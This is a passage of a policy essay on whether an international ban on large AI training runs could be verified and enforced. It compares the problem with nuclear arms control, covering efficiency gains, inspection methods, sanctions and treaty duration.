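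Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study estimating roughly two to six times, while Barnett gives 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models with earlier ones that they matched using less compute. It found a median of about ten times, but calls the method quite unreliable because there were so few cases.

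| Yearly gain in efficiency | Length of the run after one year | Time until the model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 72 days | 9 years |
| 3 times | 48 days | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 24 days | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 14 days | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.4 days | 1.5 years |

The last column assumes that the improvement continues at the same rate. At that point a developer could train the model without violating MIRI's proposed ban.

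A limit on uranium does not weaken in this way. Better centrifuges enrich uranium faster, just as better chips train models faster, but a bomb still needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235. Improved bomb designs can use less material, but the reduction is far smaller than sixtyfold. The US Department of Energy's planning figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's.

Shorter runs also leave less time to respond. If inspectors visit every 30 days and a prohibited run starts just after a visit, they will have 115 days left to stop a 145-day run when they return, but only 18 to stop a 48-day run. A 14-day run would be over before they returned.

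Negotiators could lower the threshold each year, but they would have to agree on how fast methods were improving. MIRI's proposal would also restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world.

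Two things make the problem somewhat less severe. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible test. Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain over a decade could be as little as twentyfold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.3 times a year. An earlier general estimate was 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred-millionth of the proposed ban's threshold, so the result is weak evidence about runs just below that threshold.

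### What inspectors could check

Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate would have to check declared sites and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks and argue that each, if fully developed, could provide largely independent evidence of compliance.

| Layer | What it could detect | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Programs, models or data that differ from the declaration | Some versions are already common | Designs that both countries trust and a state cannot tamper with |
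| Devices that read traffic between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Possibly some suitable hardware | Vetted devices, analysis software and small computing clusters that both countries trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the operator declared | Possibly some suitable sensors | Tamper-proof enclosures, tests for faked records and better estimates of the power each task needs |
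| Whistleblowers | False declarations and secret projects | Programmes in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a determined state |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Precedents in arms control | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Hidden chips, data centres and projects | Existing agencies | Findings that other countries can check |

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, and the nuclear cases give some reason to take them seriously. Chang Hsien-yi in Taiwan and Hussein Kamel in Iraq revealed work that inspectors had missed. But a government cannot count on a defection, and neither man came forward until the secret work was well advanced.

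Inspectors could also begin counting chips now. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says they could do this by visiting data centres, and could install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Most of the other tools it describes would need years of research. One of the more promising would restrict how fast data can leave a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but they could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

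Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing just by counting them. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that operators record what each chip does, and that inspectors rerun some of that work in a computing centre both countries trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

This could require great precision. At the rate assumed above, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, the rest is still enough for 63 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent to rule out even one. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with measurement errors at plants that handle nuclear powders and liquids. A higher threshold would make accounting easier, since inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by accounting for only about 92 per cent of the year's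 computation.

Undeclared data centres would be harder to find than undeclared enrichment plants in at least one respect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that enrichment releases distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and that computing leaves no obvious equivalent. Inspectors would depend more on sales records, electricity use and intelligence.

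Inspectors with access to a declared data centre could tell whether its chips were still there and confirm that they were switched off. McGuire's view that any AI safety agreement with China would be impossible to verify is therefore too sweeping. But inspectors could not yet reliably distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one without seeing a lot of secret work, and nobody can offer much assurance about small research projects.

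### The dual-use problem

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies to explain why states limit some and not others. They considered how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, that access exposes many other secrets.

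Long-range missiles are distinctive and have few uses, so the United States and the Soviet Union could limit them. Enrichment plants are harder to judge from outside because they can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so most governments could admit inspectors without revealing much else.

Weapons against satellites fell into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread. When the two superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to include the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites. The Americans said the Shuttle was a civilian craft but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about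 other American space systems. The two countries never agreed on a ban, although they accepted intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. They propose that leading governments and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This could help with limits on AI in weapons but would not restrain a civilian model that was dangerous in its own right.

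A limit on the size of training runs would apply whatever the model is for, so inspectors would not need to decide whether a run was military or civilian. Under the INF Treaty, they likewise did not need to ask what an SS-20 was for, because the ban was total. But a limit on training would also stop useful civilian models. Another reason to concentrate on training, given in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), is that AI's integration into the economy matters most once developers deploy a model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses Vaynman and Volpe's argument to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Their argument is weaker against a limit on a small number of very large runs, although the data centres involved would still hold other secrets.

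### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The best reason to expect the nuclear experience to carry over is that frontier AI, like enrichment, needs scarce equipment from a few suppliers. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power. They need a lot of electricity and cooling, which makes them easier for governments to find than Iraq's centrifuge laboratory was.

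This advantage may not last. Chips are spreading more widely as companies sell more of them, and China is building its own supply chain. Developers are also learning to split a training run across several sites. If negotiators wait, they may have more chips to track and be less confident that they have found them all.

Shared danger also helped produce nuclear limits. McGuire notes that American-Soviet negotiations achieved nothing substantial before the Cuban missile crisis, but that within nine months of it the two countries had agreed to a hotline and the partial test ban. He thinks Chinese leaders take arms control less seriously because they never went through such a crisis. A serious accident or attack involving AI might persuade the American and Chinese governments to accept limits, but waiting for one would be a large risk, because by then developers might already have trained and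 copied a dangerous model.

The greatest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Barnett says that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Libya's disarmament was convincing partly because its centrifuge parts were flown to Tennessee, but a government could hand over a model and still have a copy. Even if it destroyed every copy, it could not prove that it had, which would put it in a position like Iraq's after 1991.

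Governments ran most of the nuclear programmes they negotiated over, but private American companies train the leading AI models and have their own investors, customers and secrets. During negotiations on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for restrictions on inspections that might reveal trade secrets. AI companies, which would have more to protect, would probably press for similar restrictions.

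The small number of skilled AI researchers could also make cheating harder. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a secret project that recruited many of them might attract attention. As AI systems take over more of the research, a government would need fewer people for such a project.

### Enforcement

A treaty could set out in advance what happens to a country that breaks it. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and let members disrupt dangerous projects if those failed. Daley prefers graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or losing access to the other country's market. These would make it clearer which sanctions a country could avoid by complying, which would raise r.

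Sanctions might still come too late. The dispute process and snapback in the Iran deal could take up to 65 days. By then, a 145-day training run would still be under way, but a 48-day run would have finished, and sanctions could not undo the training. An AI agreement would therefore need to let inspectors suspend a suspicious run while governments argued about it.

How well sanctions work also depends on who has broken the agreement. The United States and China could together threaten most smaller countries with the loss of chips and trade. Miller's findings suggest that such a threat works best on dependent states that have not yet started a programme. It would work less well between the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that neither could halt the other's AI development, and that the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged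 reputation. Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty shows that this can be a weak deterrent.

Denying chips would be more direct. Factories could stop supplying a country that broke the agreement, although it would keep the chips it already had. Some proposals Finke describes go further and give signatories digital keys to each other's AI data centres, so any of them could stop the others' work by withholding its key. This would be fast enough to interrupt even a short run. It would also let a rival switch off computers that businesses and hospitals rely on, so few governments are likely to accept it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such powers, which would reduce the danger but make enforcement slower.

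Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It relies on the threat of force rather than on sanctions, and it requires neither a treaty nor inspectors.

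The threat works only if rivals can recognise a bid for dominance in time, which is hard when ordinary commercial development looks much the same. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed a rival was close to a decisive advance. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He also notes that covert attacks are hard to attribute, and therefore hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Blaming the wrong country for an attack could be disastrous between nuclear powers.

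Sabotage could also make a verifiable limit harder to reach. States that expect an attack have good reason to bury their data centres, spread out their chips and keep copies of their models elsewhere. Iraq hid its nuclear programme better after Israel bombed Osirak, and Iran shut out inspectors after the strikes of 2025. A government that feared sabotage would treat a list of its data centres as a list of targets, so e would rise. Supporters can reply that this fear might push both countries towards an agreement, but it could do so only if each believed that accepting inspection would make an attack less likely.

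### How an agreement would end

Governments will also want to know how long they would be bound. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions under which its members would have achieved their aim and could end the whole treaty. The treaties mainly deal with countries that want to leave early.

He recommends an AI agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would postpone the hardest argument, which is over when to relax the limits. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend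 the five years preparing for a race, much as Iran could expect to install better centrifuges after the tenth year of its deal.

A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. He is mainly concerned with a country outside the agreement catching up, but a member that left would already have its data centres and chips. If it waited out the notice and then began a 48-day run, the others would have less than six months' warning.

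Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place shortens breakout time. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. They would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Their plan resembles the 1994 freeze in North Korea more than the removal of Libya's equipment, and it has the same weakness as the freeze, since a member that walks out still has its equipment.

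Even if nobody leaves, a fixed limit on compute would become less strict over the five years. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end could produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Unless the members also restricted research, they would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep the limit as strict as it was when they agreed to it.
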